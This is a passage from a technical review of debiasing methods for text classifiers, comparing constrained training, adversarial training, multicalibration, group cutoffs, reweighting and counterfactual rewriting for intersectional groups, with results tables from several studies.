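| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the diagnosis much harder for a linear classifier to predict, but left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The modified version leaked about as much but preserved most of the accuracy. The remaining leak is largely nonlinear. Linear classifiers alone scored 0.606 at detecting the tube after LEACE and 0.624 after the modified version.

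The benefit depends on a strong association. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with 85 pairs of attributes of celebrity faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Most of these pairs are weakly associated. The modified version reduced the damage from erasure for the most strongly associated pairs, but the reduction across all pairs was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

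Their method covers two task classes and two groups, where it removes at most two directions. This number grows quickly with more classes and groups, since $c$ task classes and $k$ groups give up to $c(k-1)$ differences between averages to remove. The 28 professions and two genders in Bias in Bios give up to 28 differences. With 60 groups, formed by combining three attributes with 3, 5 and 4 values, the same professions would give up to 1,652, more than twice as many as BERT has dimensions. The data would also be sparse, since splitting the 1,406 rappers into 60 groups would leave an average of 23 in each.

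## Can training or decision rules enforce fairness for many groups?

Erasure affects a classifier's error rates only indirectly, and it has sometimes left large gaps in true positive rate (TPR) even when gender was hard to predict. Developers can instead add a limit on the gap to the training objective, or keep the trained classifier and change how its scores become decisions. Both approaches have narrowed gaps in experiments on text, but less reliably as the groups become smaller and more numerous.

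### A constraint for every group

Constrained training looks for the most accurate classifier whose TPR for every listed group stays close to the overall TPR. Subramanian and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \gamma_g\,\lvert T_g-T\rvert\le\nu\ \text{ for every group } g$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, $L$ is its prediction error on the training data, and $\nu$ is the largest weighted deviation allowed. The weight $\gamma_g$ is either 1 or the group's size divided by its number of positive cases. If 20% of a group's tweets are hateful, the second option gives a weight of 5, so a limit of 0.05 allows a deviation of 0.01.

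Ordinary learning algorithms can't handle such constraints directly, so each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda_g$ that determines how heavily a violation counts:

$$L(\theta)+\sum_g \lambda_g\left(\gamma_g\,\lvert T_g-T\rvert-\nu\right)$$

Training becomes a game between two players. One adjusts $\theta$ to minimize this total, while the other adjusts the multipliers to maximize it. Suppose all the weights are 1, the limit is 0.05 and the TPR for women of colour is 0.15 below the overall rate. The second player raises that group's multiplier in proportion to the excess of 0.10, which increases the first player's penalty for the gap. Once the gap is below 0.05, the multiplier shrinks.

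A TPR is calculated by counting decisions, and a tiny change in $\theta$ usually changes no decision, so the count gives the learning algorithm no direction in which to adjust $\theta$. Software for constrained training therefore typically replaces the count with a smooth approximation. The game may also never converge to a single classifier. Subramanian and colleagues ran it for up to 100 rounds on tweets and 500 on biographies, then chose among the resulting classifiers using separate development data.

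A bad classifier can still satisfy the constraints. One that marks every tweet as hateful has a TPR of 1 for every group, and only the prediction error in the objective discourages this. A network that has memorised its training texts also has a TPR of 1 for every group on those texts, even if its rates on new texts are unequal.

#### Which groups should the constraints cover?

Subramanian and colleagues compared constraints on the independent groups, the fully crossed groups and all partial crossings. For each version they picked the classifier with the lowest average violation on the development data, allowing a loss of up to 5% or 10% in performance. These are the results on about 5,000 test tweets, with violations measured across all 80 groups:

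| Constraints on | F-score (5%) | Largest violation | Average violation | F-score (10%) | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 |
| Independent groups | 0.777 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.031 |
| Fully crossed groups | 0.772 | 0.254 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.172 | 0.043 |
| All partial crossings | 0.759 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.047 |

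In the paper's figures, constraints on all partial crossings gave the smallest maximum violation, but constraints on the independent groups gave the lowest average violation at both allowances. The paper's text nevertheless describes the constraints on all partial crossings as the fairest on both measures. With a 10% allowance, constraints on the independent groups cut the average from 0.102 to 0.031, but one group's TPR was still 0.274 away from the overall rate. Constraints on all partial crossings reduced that largest deviation to 0.150 but left a higher average, 0.047. Which is better depends on whether a developer cares more about the typical group or the worst-treated one.

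The independent groups may do well on average because there are only eight, each with thousands of training tweets, so their constraints are more likely to hold on new data. The version with all partial crossings also lost the most performance. Its F-score of 0.715 is 11% below the untreated classifier's. This drop is slightly larger than the allowance because the allowance applied to the development data.

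For nurses and surgeons, there are only two attributes, gender and economic status:

| Constraints on | F-score (5%) | Largest violation | Average violation | F-score (10%) | Largest violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| Independent groups | 0.953 | 0.134 | 0.041 | 0.940 | 0.102 | 0.028 |
| Fully crossed groups | 0.949 | 0.225 | 0.065 | 0.908 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
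| All partial crossings | 0.951 | 0.170 | 0.049 | 0.905 | 0.137 | 0.035 |

On this task, the independent groups did best or tied for best in every column. They reduced the largest violation from 0.350 to 0.134 with almost no loss of performance. Nullspace projection never brought it below 0.224, even with the larger allowance.

Only 13% of the nurses are men, and only 2.5% are based outside wealthy countries. If gender and location are independent among nurses, a test set of 5,400 biographies contains fewer than 18 male nurses from outside wealthy countries, so constraints on that group rest on very little data. Subramanian and colleagues also don't report true positive rates for individual groups, so it is unclear whether the gaps narrowed because the worst-treated groups gained or because other groups lost.

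### One adversary or several?

Adversarial training penalises the main model whenever a second model can predict a protected attribute from its representation. With several attributes, a developer can train one adversary for each. If $A_i$ is the prediction error of adversary $i$ and $\mu$ the weight of the penalty, the main model minimises

$$L(\theta)-\mu\sum_i A_i$$

while each adversary tries to make its own $A_i$ as small as possible. This needs few labels per adversary, but it can miss combinations. In the earlier example of $x = ab$, where $a$ stands for gender and $b$ for race, neither a gender adversary nor a race adversary can do better than guess, so the main model has no reason to remove $x$.

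A single adversary that predicts the full combination would detect $x$, but it is weak on rare groups. If one of 60 combinations makes up only 0.1% of the training texts, never predicting it barely raises the adversary's loss, so hiding it barely improves the main model's objective. Giving rare groups more weight increases their effect on the loss, but the adversary still has to learn from a handful of texts and may memorise them.

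Neither arrangement guarantees equal true positive rates (TPRs). Hiding group membership from the adversary pushes the classifier towards making each prediction at the same rate for every group. To target TPRs, a developer can also give the adversary the true label, so that it learns to detect group differences among people in the same class.

### Do the gains last as attributes are added?

Maheshwari and colleagues compared an unconstrained classifier, trained only for accuracy, with four debiasing methods: adversarial training, nullspace projection, FairGrad and Fair MixUp. FairGrad adjusts each group's weight throughout training according to how fairly the current classifier treats that group. Fair MixUp blends examples from different groups and penalises the classifier if its output changes too much along the path from one group to another. All five approaches used the same small neural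 network, and each could also be trained on rebalanced data. The comparison did not include the kind of constrained training that Subramanian and colleagues used.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested debiasing methods on hate speech, the numeracy and anxiety tasks from the survey data, and a set of celebrity photos. Every attribute had two values. They started with one attribute, added the others one at a time, and recorded the result for the worst-off group. With one or two attributes, the debiasing methods generally matched or beat the unconstrained classifier. With three or more, the advantage mostly disappeared. On the photos, the best method improved the worst-off group's result by 0.26 with one attribute, but by only 0.03 with four. On numeracy, FairGrad and adversarial training clearly raised the lowest true positive rate with one attribute, but with three, the unconstrained classifier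 beat every debiasing method except nullspace projection.

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the decline in the worst-off group's results to each group having fewer training examples. Noisy measurement may be part of why the methods appear to converge, because the lowest of many noisy rates depends partly on chance, whichever method produced it.

The anxiety task shows what this can mean in practice. These are averages over five training runs:

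| Method | Best group's false positive rate | Worst group's false positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial training | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| FairGrad | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Fair MixUp | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Only nullspace projection helped the worst-off group, and its advantage of 0.01 is smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.03). FairGrad and Fair MixUp raised that group's false positive rate by 9 and 11 points. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases, barely reflects these differences. It is also low throughout, given that guessing would score 0.5, so the text answers may contain too little information about anxiety for any method to do much better.

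### Newer training objectives

#### Penalising shared information

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, add a penalty based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable helps to predict another. If $A$ is a person's full combination of attributes, the version for equal TPRs minimises

$$L(\theta)+\eta\, I(A;\hat{Y}\mid Y=1)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if every combination has the same TPR. In the example of fairness gerrymandering with TPRs of 0.9 and 0.7, the mutual information is zero for gender alone and for race alone, but 0.047 bits for the combination. The penalty therefore detects a disparity that single-attribute checks miss.

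But the penalty gives large groups more weight. If a group with 1% of the positive cases has a TPR of 0.4 and the overall rate is 0.8, it adds only about 0.0055 bits, even though its deviation is four times as large as those in the gerrymandering example. Training also has to estimate the penalty from small batches. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data is missing from about 77% of random batches of 256, and Monnier and colleagues warn that batches need to include every group.

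Tests of the method used census records with eight groups and celebrity photos with four, but no text. In predicting hair colour, the strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by at most 9.1%. Equalising true positive rates on the census records worked less well than equalising selection rates, especially for non-white groups, because only people with high incomes counted as positive cases.

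#### Ignoring differences that may be chance

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) presents a method called SAFER that mainly penalises gaps too large to be explained by chance. It scores the result using the confidence intervals from Ferrara and colleagues' size-adaptive test. If a measured TPR gap is 0.15 and the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.26, the gap adds 0.04 to the score. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.35, the gap adds nothing. Training uses a related significance test that is easier to optimise, plus a very small penalty that always applies to every group.

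The experiments used five tabular datasets with up to 285 groups. On a German credit dataset with almost no statistically significant gaps, SAFER kept the prediction loss at about 0.53 even under a strong penalty. Without the significance test, correcting gaps that may have been noise raised the loss to about 0.69, the same as giving every applicant a 50% chance.

But a real disparity in a small group can also fail the test, and SAFER then does little to reduce it. The score used to compare SAFER with other methods ignores these disparities too, so the harm could not show up in that comparison.

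#### Adding only the constraints that matter

In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, search for the group it treats most unfairly, add a constraint for that group if the violation exceeds the limit, and train again. This avoids listing every constraint in advance. They use mixed-integer optimisation, a family of exact search methods for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, for both the training and the search.

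One dataset has twelve attributes and about 56 million possible groups, yet no training run in the experiments needed more than 47 constraints. This is partly because the fairness measure multiplies each gap by the group's share of the data, as Kearns and colleagues proposed. With the usual limit of 0.01, the method therefore never adds a constraint for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data.

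On new data, the violations mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit. Němeček and colleagues also found groups with larger violations than Kearns and colleagues' algorithm had detected, so a classifier can pass an approximate search but fail an exact one. These experiments used linear classifiers trained on samples of 10,000 people from US census data, with up to four hours for each run. The paper has no experiments on text, where even a linear classifier on top of BERT takes 768 inputs.

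### Separate cutoffs for each group

A classifier usually produces a score, and a cutoff turns the score into a decision. Lowering the cutoff for women from 0.5 to 0.4 would correctly identify the women surgeons who score between those values, but it would also label some other women as surgeons. A developer can set a group's TPR almost anywhere between 0 and 1 by moving that group's cutoff. Separate cutoffs can therefore equalise the TPRs of any number of non-overlapping groups, at least on the data used to choose the cutoffs.

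Setting a separate cutoff for each group is less useful when the groups are small. Suppose a developer has ten positive cases from a group and sets the cutoff at the eighth-highest score, to get a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8. On new cases the expected TPR is $8/11$, or about 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.13. With 60 groups of this size, the real TPRs would differ widely even though all 60 were 0.8 on the data used to choose the cutoffs.

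*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that when groups overlap, the best rule for a variety of fairness constraints needs only one parameter per listed group. For three attributes with 3, 5 and 4 values, equalising the 12 single-attribute groups takes 12 parameters instead of a cutoff for each of the 60 combinations. That rule can still be unfair to combinations of these groups, a problem called fairness gerrymandering. Preventing it by listing every group defined by one or more attributes would take 119 parameters.

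*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) tests decision rules applied after training, using Bias in Bios as one of its datasets. Methods that intervened during training could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases, particularly with many output classes, they could not make the groups as equal as the post-training rules did. Bias in Bios has only two gender labels and many examples of each, which is a favourable setting for adjusting decisions.

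#### A test with eight groups

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. The groups are those a comment mentions, and each comment counts only towards the first one, so the experiment does not cover combinations. Surana compared ordinary training, separate cutoffs and group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), a training method that keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest loss. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate is than for comments that mention no group:

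| Group mentioned | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Christians | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Women | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Men | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

The cutoffs barely helped, and the gap for comments about Muslims grew. The test data had 247 such comments, so chance could account for that change. Surana attributes the general failure to a few harmless comments that the classifier gives extremely high toxicity scores, which no reasonable cutoff can correct. That explanation fits the classifiers trained with group DRO better than the one in this test, which had ordinary training and scored only 0.5% of the harmless comments about white people above 0.9.

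A simpler explanation is that the classifier ranks these comments poorly. Given one toxic and one harmless comment about white people, it ranks the toxic one higher only 76% of the time, compared with 94% for comments in general. A cutoff can give such a group any TPR, but it can't separate toxic comments from harmless ones with the same score. Surana tried to equalise total error rates, which is harder than equalising TPRs.

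Another decision rule leaves uncertain cases to a human moderator. When the ordinary classifier decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments about white people was still 11.4 points higher than for comments that mentioned no group, because the classifier made many of its mistakes about them with high confidence. With group DRO, the classifier's error rate rose as it left more comments to the moderator, so its confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

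### Changing the labels before training

Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo (2022), in *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*, change the training labels before training a classifier on them. "Binary" in the title refers to the output classes. The method splits the main task into yes-or-no questions, such as "nurse or not?", but keeps all the values of the protected attribute. For each question, it changes the labels as little as possible so that every group has the same average label.

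The adjustment turns the labels into fractions, which have to add up to 1 for each person. Rescaling them to do so can bring back the difference between groups. Suppose that after the adjustment both groups average 0.5 for nurse, 0.25 for surgeon and 0.5 for teacher. The first group is a single person with these labels, which rescale to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second group has two people, one labelled (1, 0.5, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1). Rescaling the first person's labels gives (0.67, 0.33, 0), so the group's average becomes 0.33 for nurse, 0.17 for surgeon and 0.5 for teacher. The method therefore alternates between adjusting and rescaling, usually for 50 to 100 rounds, until the group averages match and each person's labels add up to 1.

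Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a five-valued attribute in simulated data and four age bands in a test on images of skin conditions. On those images, the largest difference between age groups in average score for any condition fell from 11.1 to 5.0 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. The simpler approach of adjusting each class once and rescaling did equally well. None of the datasets consisted of text.

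The method equalises how often groups receive each label. It can't target true positive rates because there are no errors to compare before training. This is a serious drawback for professions. Most surgeons in Bias in Bios are men, so giving men and women the same average label for "surgeon" would require changing correct labels.

### Making scores mean the same for every group

A classifier is calibrated if 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are in fact positive, and likewise for every other score. Multicalibration requires this within each listed group as well. For a classifier $f$, every group $g$ and every score $v$,

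$$E\,[\,Y \mid f(X)=v,\ X\in g\,]=v$$

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a classifier's scores to match the actual rates within every group. It proved that a classifier can come as close to this as desired for any collection of large groups, even if they overlap. The usual algorithm divides the scores into bands and looks for a group whose average score in some band is wrong. If comments about Muslims with scores around 0.6 are toxic only 40% of the time, it lowers those scores by 0.2. Some of those comments also mention women, so the change may make the scores for comments about women less accurate, and the algorithm searches again. The process must end because correcting an average error of $\Delta$ on a share $p$ of the texts reduces the mean squared error by $p\Delta^2$, and the mean squared error can't fall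 below zero.

Multicalibration does not imply equal true positive rates (TPRs). Suppose 100 men all have a score of 0.8 for "surgeon", and 80 of them are surgeons. Among 100 women, 50 have a score of 0.8 and 40 of these are surgeons, while the other 50 have a score of 0.4 and 20 of these are surgeons. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both genders. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier identifies all 80 male surgeons but only 40 of the 60 female surgeons.

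#### Does it help on text?

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on tables, images and text. The text came from Civil Comments and Amazon product reviews, and each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the algorithms did not reduce the calibration error of the worst group. They could help large language and vision models, but the results depended heavily on the settings. Ordinary calibration, which ignores groups, sometimes worked nearly as well and took far less computation.

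The algorithms also need a lot of data. According to Hansen and colleagues, the original algorithm typically needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\alpha^4$ for its guarantee, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error. Halving the allowed error therefore multiplies the required data by 16. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), the algorithms are difficult to use in practice partly because they have to keep rounding scores into bands.

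In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) avoid the rounding during training. They correct the scores with many small decision trees, each of which can combine one question about the score with one about group membership. Their tests include Civil Comments, with eight groups mentioned in the comments, and they conclude that ordinary training often isn't enough to achieve multicalibration. But their error measure weights each group by its size, whereas Hansen and colleagues report the calibration error within the worst group, whatever its size.

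On Civil Comments, Surana also found that after ordinary training, the average calibration error was 0.013 overall but between 0.039 and 0.144 for the eight groups. Small samples exaggerate this contrast. If ten comments each have a 20% chance of being toxic and the classifier scores them all at 0.2, the measured share will still differ from 0.2 by about 0.1 on average. The group with the largest error, comments about Jews, had only 83 test comments spread over up to 15 score bands. In another case of levelling down, Group DRO made the differences between groups statistically insignificant but raised the overall calibration error to 0.134.

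*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration that is part of hundreds of models at Meta and does not require anyone to specify the groups. The paper presents this version mainly as a way to improve the models' performance, so Meta's use of it is not evidence that those models treat protected groups more fairly.

### Which methods need to know a person's group?

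All the training methods described here use group labels during training, but constraints, adversaries and penalties don't require them afterwards. Neither does changing the labels before training. Separate cutoffs need the group for every new text, as do multicalibration methods that take group membership as an input, such as Jin and colleagues' trees.

A person's group is usually easier to identify when the text mentions it than when it has to be known about the author. A program can often tell from a comment itself that it is about Muslims. But if the concern is the race of the person who wrote a tweet, the platform has to record or guess every user's race. Two users who post identical tweets could then get different decisions because their recorded races differ.

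Some methods replace the recorded group with an estimate. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* includes a version that makes decisions without receiving the protected attribute. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) adjusts a classifier using estimated groups and proves upper limits on the error for the real groups. It tests the method on census data and chest X-rays.

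## Can rebalancing, rewriting or generating text make up for rare groups?

If a group has few training texts, a developer can make each one count for more, rewrite texts about other groups, or generate new ones. These methods have narrowed gaps between groups in several experiments, but they work poorly when a group has only a handful of texts.

### Balancing every combination of group and label

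A classifier can still be biased when it is trained on equal numbers of texts from each group. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative texts, split evenly between two groups of authors. But 80% of one group's texts were positive, compared with 20% of the other's. In hate speech detection, the classifier wrongly flagged 80.3% of the harmless tweets by white authors and 1.8% of those by non-white authors.

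Balancing therefore has to consider cells, where a cell contains all the texts with the same group and the same label. Suppose a hate speech dataset has 12,500 tweets by authors from three groups:

| Cell | Tweets | Weight of each tweet | Tweets kept by undersampling | Copies of each tweet in oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, hateful | 5,000 | 0.42 | 5 | 1 |
| Large group, harmless | 5,000 | 0.42 | 5 | 1 |
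| Medium group, hateful | 500 | 4.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Medium group, harmless | 1,500 | 1.4 | 5 | about 3 |
| Small group, hateful | 5 | 417 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Small group, harmless | 495 | 4.2 | 5 | about 10 |

Reweighting multiplies each tweet's contribution to the training error by a weight. With $N$ texts, $K$ groups, $C$ labels and $n_{g,y}$ texts in the cell for group $g$ and label $y$, the weight that makes all cells count equally is

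$$w_{g,y}=\frac{N}{K\,C\,n_{g,y}}$$

Undersampling cuts every cell to the size of the smallest. Here it keeps 30 tweets and discards the other 12,470, which hold almost all the information a classifier could use to learn about hate speech in general. If the smallest cell were empty, undersampling would keep no tweets.

Oversampling repeats texts until every cell has 5,000. Repeating a tweet 1,000 times has the same effect on the total training error as giving it 1,000 times the weight, so neither method adds information. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 176 for this dataset, which means that an average over the weighted tweets is about as noisy as one over 176 equally weighted tweets.

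The classifier can also learn from words that appear in those five tweets by coincidence. Suppose 100 ordinary words each occur in 5% of the small group's tweets, whether hateful or not. By chance, about two of these words will occur in at least two of the five hateful tweets. After oversampling, each of the two words appears in at least 2,000 of the group's hateful tweets but only about 250 of its harmless ones. The classifier may therefore learn to flag harmless tweets that contain them.

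### Balanced training on biographies

*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compared several kinds of balance on Bias in Bios, which has 56 cells (28 professions times two genders). The fairness measure is the root-mean-square gap in true positive rate between genders, in percentage points.

| What is balanced | Method | Training texts | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
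| Total number of men and women | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Men and women within each profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Men and women within each profession | Undersampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All 56 cells | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| All 56 cells | Undersampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Balancing the total numbers of men and women hardly changed anything, because they were already similar in the dataset. Undersampling all 56 cells left only about 90 biographies in each and lowered accuracy by 16 points. It also left a larger gap than reweighting did.

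Balancing men and women within each profession worked better with undersampling than with reweighting, although both aim for the same balance. Large weights on a few texts can make training unstable, which may explain the difference. Undersampling still discarded a lot of data, because every profession had to shrink by the same proportion as the most imbalanced one to keep its share of the data unchanged. If men make up 7% of one profession, balancing can keep only 14% of its biographies, and therefore only 14% of every other profession's.

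In the same experiments, adversarial training reached 81.1% accuracy with a gap of 12.7 points, and nullspace projection reached 70.5% with a gap of 6.7 points. Undersampling within professions fell between them in both accuracy and gap, and took less time than ordinary training.

Han and colleagues also tried giving each group its own encoder, a part of the network that processes only that group's texts, alongside one that all groups share. On tweets in two dialects, this reduced the gap from 21.5 to 13.8 points when combined with balancing. Without balancing, the gap was more than twice the ordinary classifier's (65.2 points against 31.0). With 60 groups, the network would need 61 encoders, and those for rare groups would have very few texts to learn from. The method also requires the group of each new text, unless it averages the encoders.

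#### Does the best method depend on the data?

Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, tested eight debiasing methods while changing the make-up of the training data. They mixed the original distribution $P$ of groups and labels with a balanced distribution $Q$:

$$P'=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha Q$$

If 90% of the nurses are women, $\alpha=0$ leaves the share at 90%, $\alpha=1$ reduces it to 50%, and $\alpha=2$ reverses the imbalance by reducing it to 10%. The test data stayed the same.

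No method was best in every test. On tweets with uneven numbers of happy and sad examples, reweighting was one of the two best methods. On biographies, adversarial training did best when only the gender balance within professions changed, while undersampling discarded too much data to do as well. Perfect balance did not always give the fairest result, since an ordinary classifier trained on tweets was slightly fairer when 40% of the happy tweets were in African-American English than when 50% were.

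All these experiments used two-valued attributes. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* warns that resampling and reweighting may not suit intersectional groups, because each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations and leaves some with few or no examples.

#### Four communities at once

*Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) covers tweets by African American, Hispanic, Asian and white authors. A program identified each author's group from the dialect of their tweets, though imperfectly. One dataset's training set had 8,178 toxic tweets from the African American group and 106 from the Asian group.

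One of the methods they tested, preferential sampling, deletes some training texts and adds exact copies of others. It compares only two groups, so they contrasted each disadvantaged group in turn with everyone else. Another, SMOTE, creates new examples of the rarer label by choosing points between the vectors of similar texts, and ignores groups. These are the false positive rates of a small neural network on harmless tweets, calculated from the published percentage changes:

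| Method and dataset | Groups with low rates at first | Groups with high rates at first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential sampling, Davidson | 9.5% → 30.7% | 20.7% → 35.2% | 11.2 → 4.5 |
| SMOTE, Founta | 2.1% → 51% | 16.4% → 59% | 14.3 → 8.1 |
| Word replacement, Davidson | 9.5% → 8.6% | 20.7% → 18.5% | 11.2 → 9.9 |

The first two rows show levelling down. Preferential sampling, aimed here at the African American group, made the classifier wrongly flag far more tweets from both sets of groups, which cut the gap by 60%. SMOTE had a similar effect in the Founta data, where it added many artificial toxic examples because toxic tweets are the rarer label.

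The last row shows Shrestha and Srinivasan's own method. It collects harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly flagged in a separate dataset, replaces words in them with random ones until a second classifier no longer flags the result, and adds the altered tweets to the training data as harmless examples. With the small network, it reduced the gap by 6% to 14% in all 12 runs and lowered the false positive rates on both sides. The improvement is modest, but the method does not need to balance any cells because it treats all wrongly flagged tweets alike. A group with very few tweets would still contribute very few corrections.

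### Rewriting a text for every group

Counterfactual augmentation takes existing texts and changes the group they mention. For an attribute with $k$ values, each text needs $k-1$ rewrites. For attributes with 3, 5 and 4 values, it needs

$$3\times5\times4-1=59$$

rewrites, so 10,000 texts become 600,000. Only nine of the 59 change a single attribute, while the other 50 change two or three. Complete augmentation also balances the cells, because every text appears once for every group with the same label. But most texts about a rare group are then really texts about other groups with a few words changed.

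Even a short sentence can require several kinds of change:

| Pronoun | Sentence |
|---|---|
| she | Anna is a mother of two; she works as a surgeon, and her sister taught her to sail. |
| they | Alex is a parent of two; they work as a surgeon, and their sister taught them to sail. |
| xe | Alex is a parent of two; xe works as a surgeon, and xyr sister taught xem to sail. |

A program that changes a person's pronouns by looking up words in a list can easily make mistakes. "She works" becomes "they work", but "Alex is" keeps its singular verb, and "xe" takes "works". "Her" becomes "them" or "their", depending on how it is used. "Mother" becomes "parent" when it refers to that person, but "sister" stays when it refers to someone else.

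When a program rewrites a sentence to be about a non-binary person, grammar doesn't determine which name to use. Many non-binary people have names that others associate with men or women. A program that always replaces "Anna" with "Alex" would train the classifier to associate non-binary people with neutral names.

#### When no single word states the group

Rewriting a text by replacing group words fails if the group shows in the text's dialect or topic. Liu and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical messages about visiting a friend's new home. One uses "Yes" and "going", and the other uses "Yup" and "goin", which they describe as common in African American usage. A classifier labelled the first message positive and the second negative. Neither message mentions race, so there are no group words to replace.

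Translating the whole message into another dialect would require many changes and could alter its tone. Changing topics is even harder, because a biography may mention a women's college, a mosque or decades of work experience, and replacing those details would change the facts of the person's life.

### Can a program learn to rewrite?

To avoid the errors of word lists, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a language model on examples written by people. They paid 524 crowd workers to build PANDA, a collection of 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. Each worker received a passage, a highlighted word and a target group, and changed the passage as little as possible to make the word refer to that group. The rewrites cover three categories of gender, six of race or ethnicity and five of age, but 70% change gender.

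The trained model correctly changed "her friends cheek" to "his friends cheek" when instructed to change "she" to a man, while a rule-based program produced "him friends cheek". On a standard measure of overlap with human rewrites, the model scored 86.7, against 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based programs.

#### How does it treat non-binary people?

Qian and colleagues put non-binary people in a category called "non-binary/underspecified". They acknowledge that being non-binary is different from having an unstated gender, but the two are often hard to separate in English. "They" can refer to a person known to be non-binary, to someone whose gender the writer leaves open, or to several people. Rewriting "his healthy sense of satire" as "their healthy sense of satire" therefore doesn't necessarily create a text about a non-binary person. The workers could also use neopronouns, but Qian and colleagues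 leave analyzing those rewrites to later work.

#### Errors and changed labels

Four experts checked 300 rewrites from PANDA, two per rewrite. In 25.7% of cases, at least one expert marked the rewrite as incomplete or incorrect, often because the worker had missed a pronoun. One rewrite turned "her parents" into "her young adult parents", which is grammatical but odd. The team also removed 43 examples in which the rewrite created a new racial slur or presented a historically oppressed group as an oppressor.

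Rewriting a text to be about a different group can also make its original label wrong. Qian and colleagues point out that some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on marginalised groups, so a hateful statement about women may no longer count as hate speech when it is rewritten to be about men. If the rewritten copy keeps the old label, the classifier learns from an incorrect label.

#### Does training on the rewrites help?

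Qian and colleagues replaced training passages with rewritten versions, so the dataset did not grow. They tested RoBERTa on five general language tasks, such as judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions mean the same. Training on the rewritten data reduced the share of RoBERTa's predictions that changed when the rewriting model altered the test passages, from 4.66% to 3.23% on average. RoBERTa's average performance on a slightly larger set of tasks fell only from 84.3 to 83.9.

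However, the same model rewrote both the training and the test passages, so RoBERTa may have partly adapted to that model's style. The measure also does not compare error rates between groups. A classifier that misses surgeons from every group equally often after a rewrite would score well, even if it made more mistakes on biographies written by real members of one group.

Results also differed by attribute in another experiment, in which the team trained a version of RoBERTa from scratch on 160 gigabytes of rewritten text. They compared the probabilities it assigned to sentences that differed only in a description of a person. The share of comparisons with a significant difference fell from 40.6% to 35.7% for gender and from 28.4% to 27.6% for race, but rose from 36.4% to 41.7% for age.

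The rewriter changes one attribute at a time. Qian and colleagues leave combinations to future work because ordinary texts rarely state a person's gender, race and age together, and adding the missing attributes can make the text sound unnatural. Errors would also accumulate if the rewriter ran three times, once for each attribute. If each pass had the 25.7% error rate of the human rewrites and the errors were independent, 41% of the results would be free of errors.

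### Building examples from larger groups

In their 2024 work on synthetic data, Maheshwari and colleagues generate representations instead of text. They start from the fact that every intersectional group belongs to larger groups. In the hate speech data, there are 3,277 tweets by African American men under 45, who also belong to three broader groups: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. The method draws one tweet with the same label from each broader group and combines their vectors:

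$$x_{\text{new}}=\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\lambda_3x_3$$

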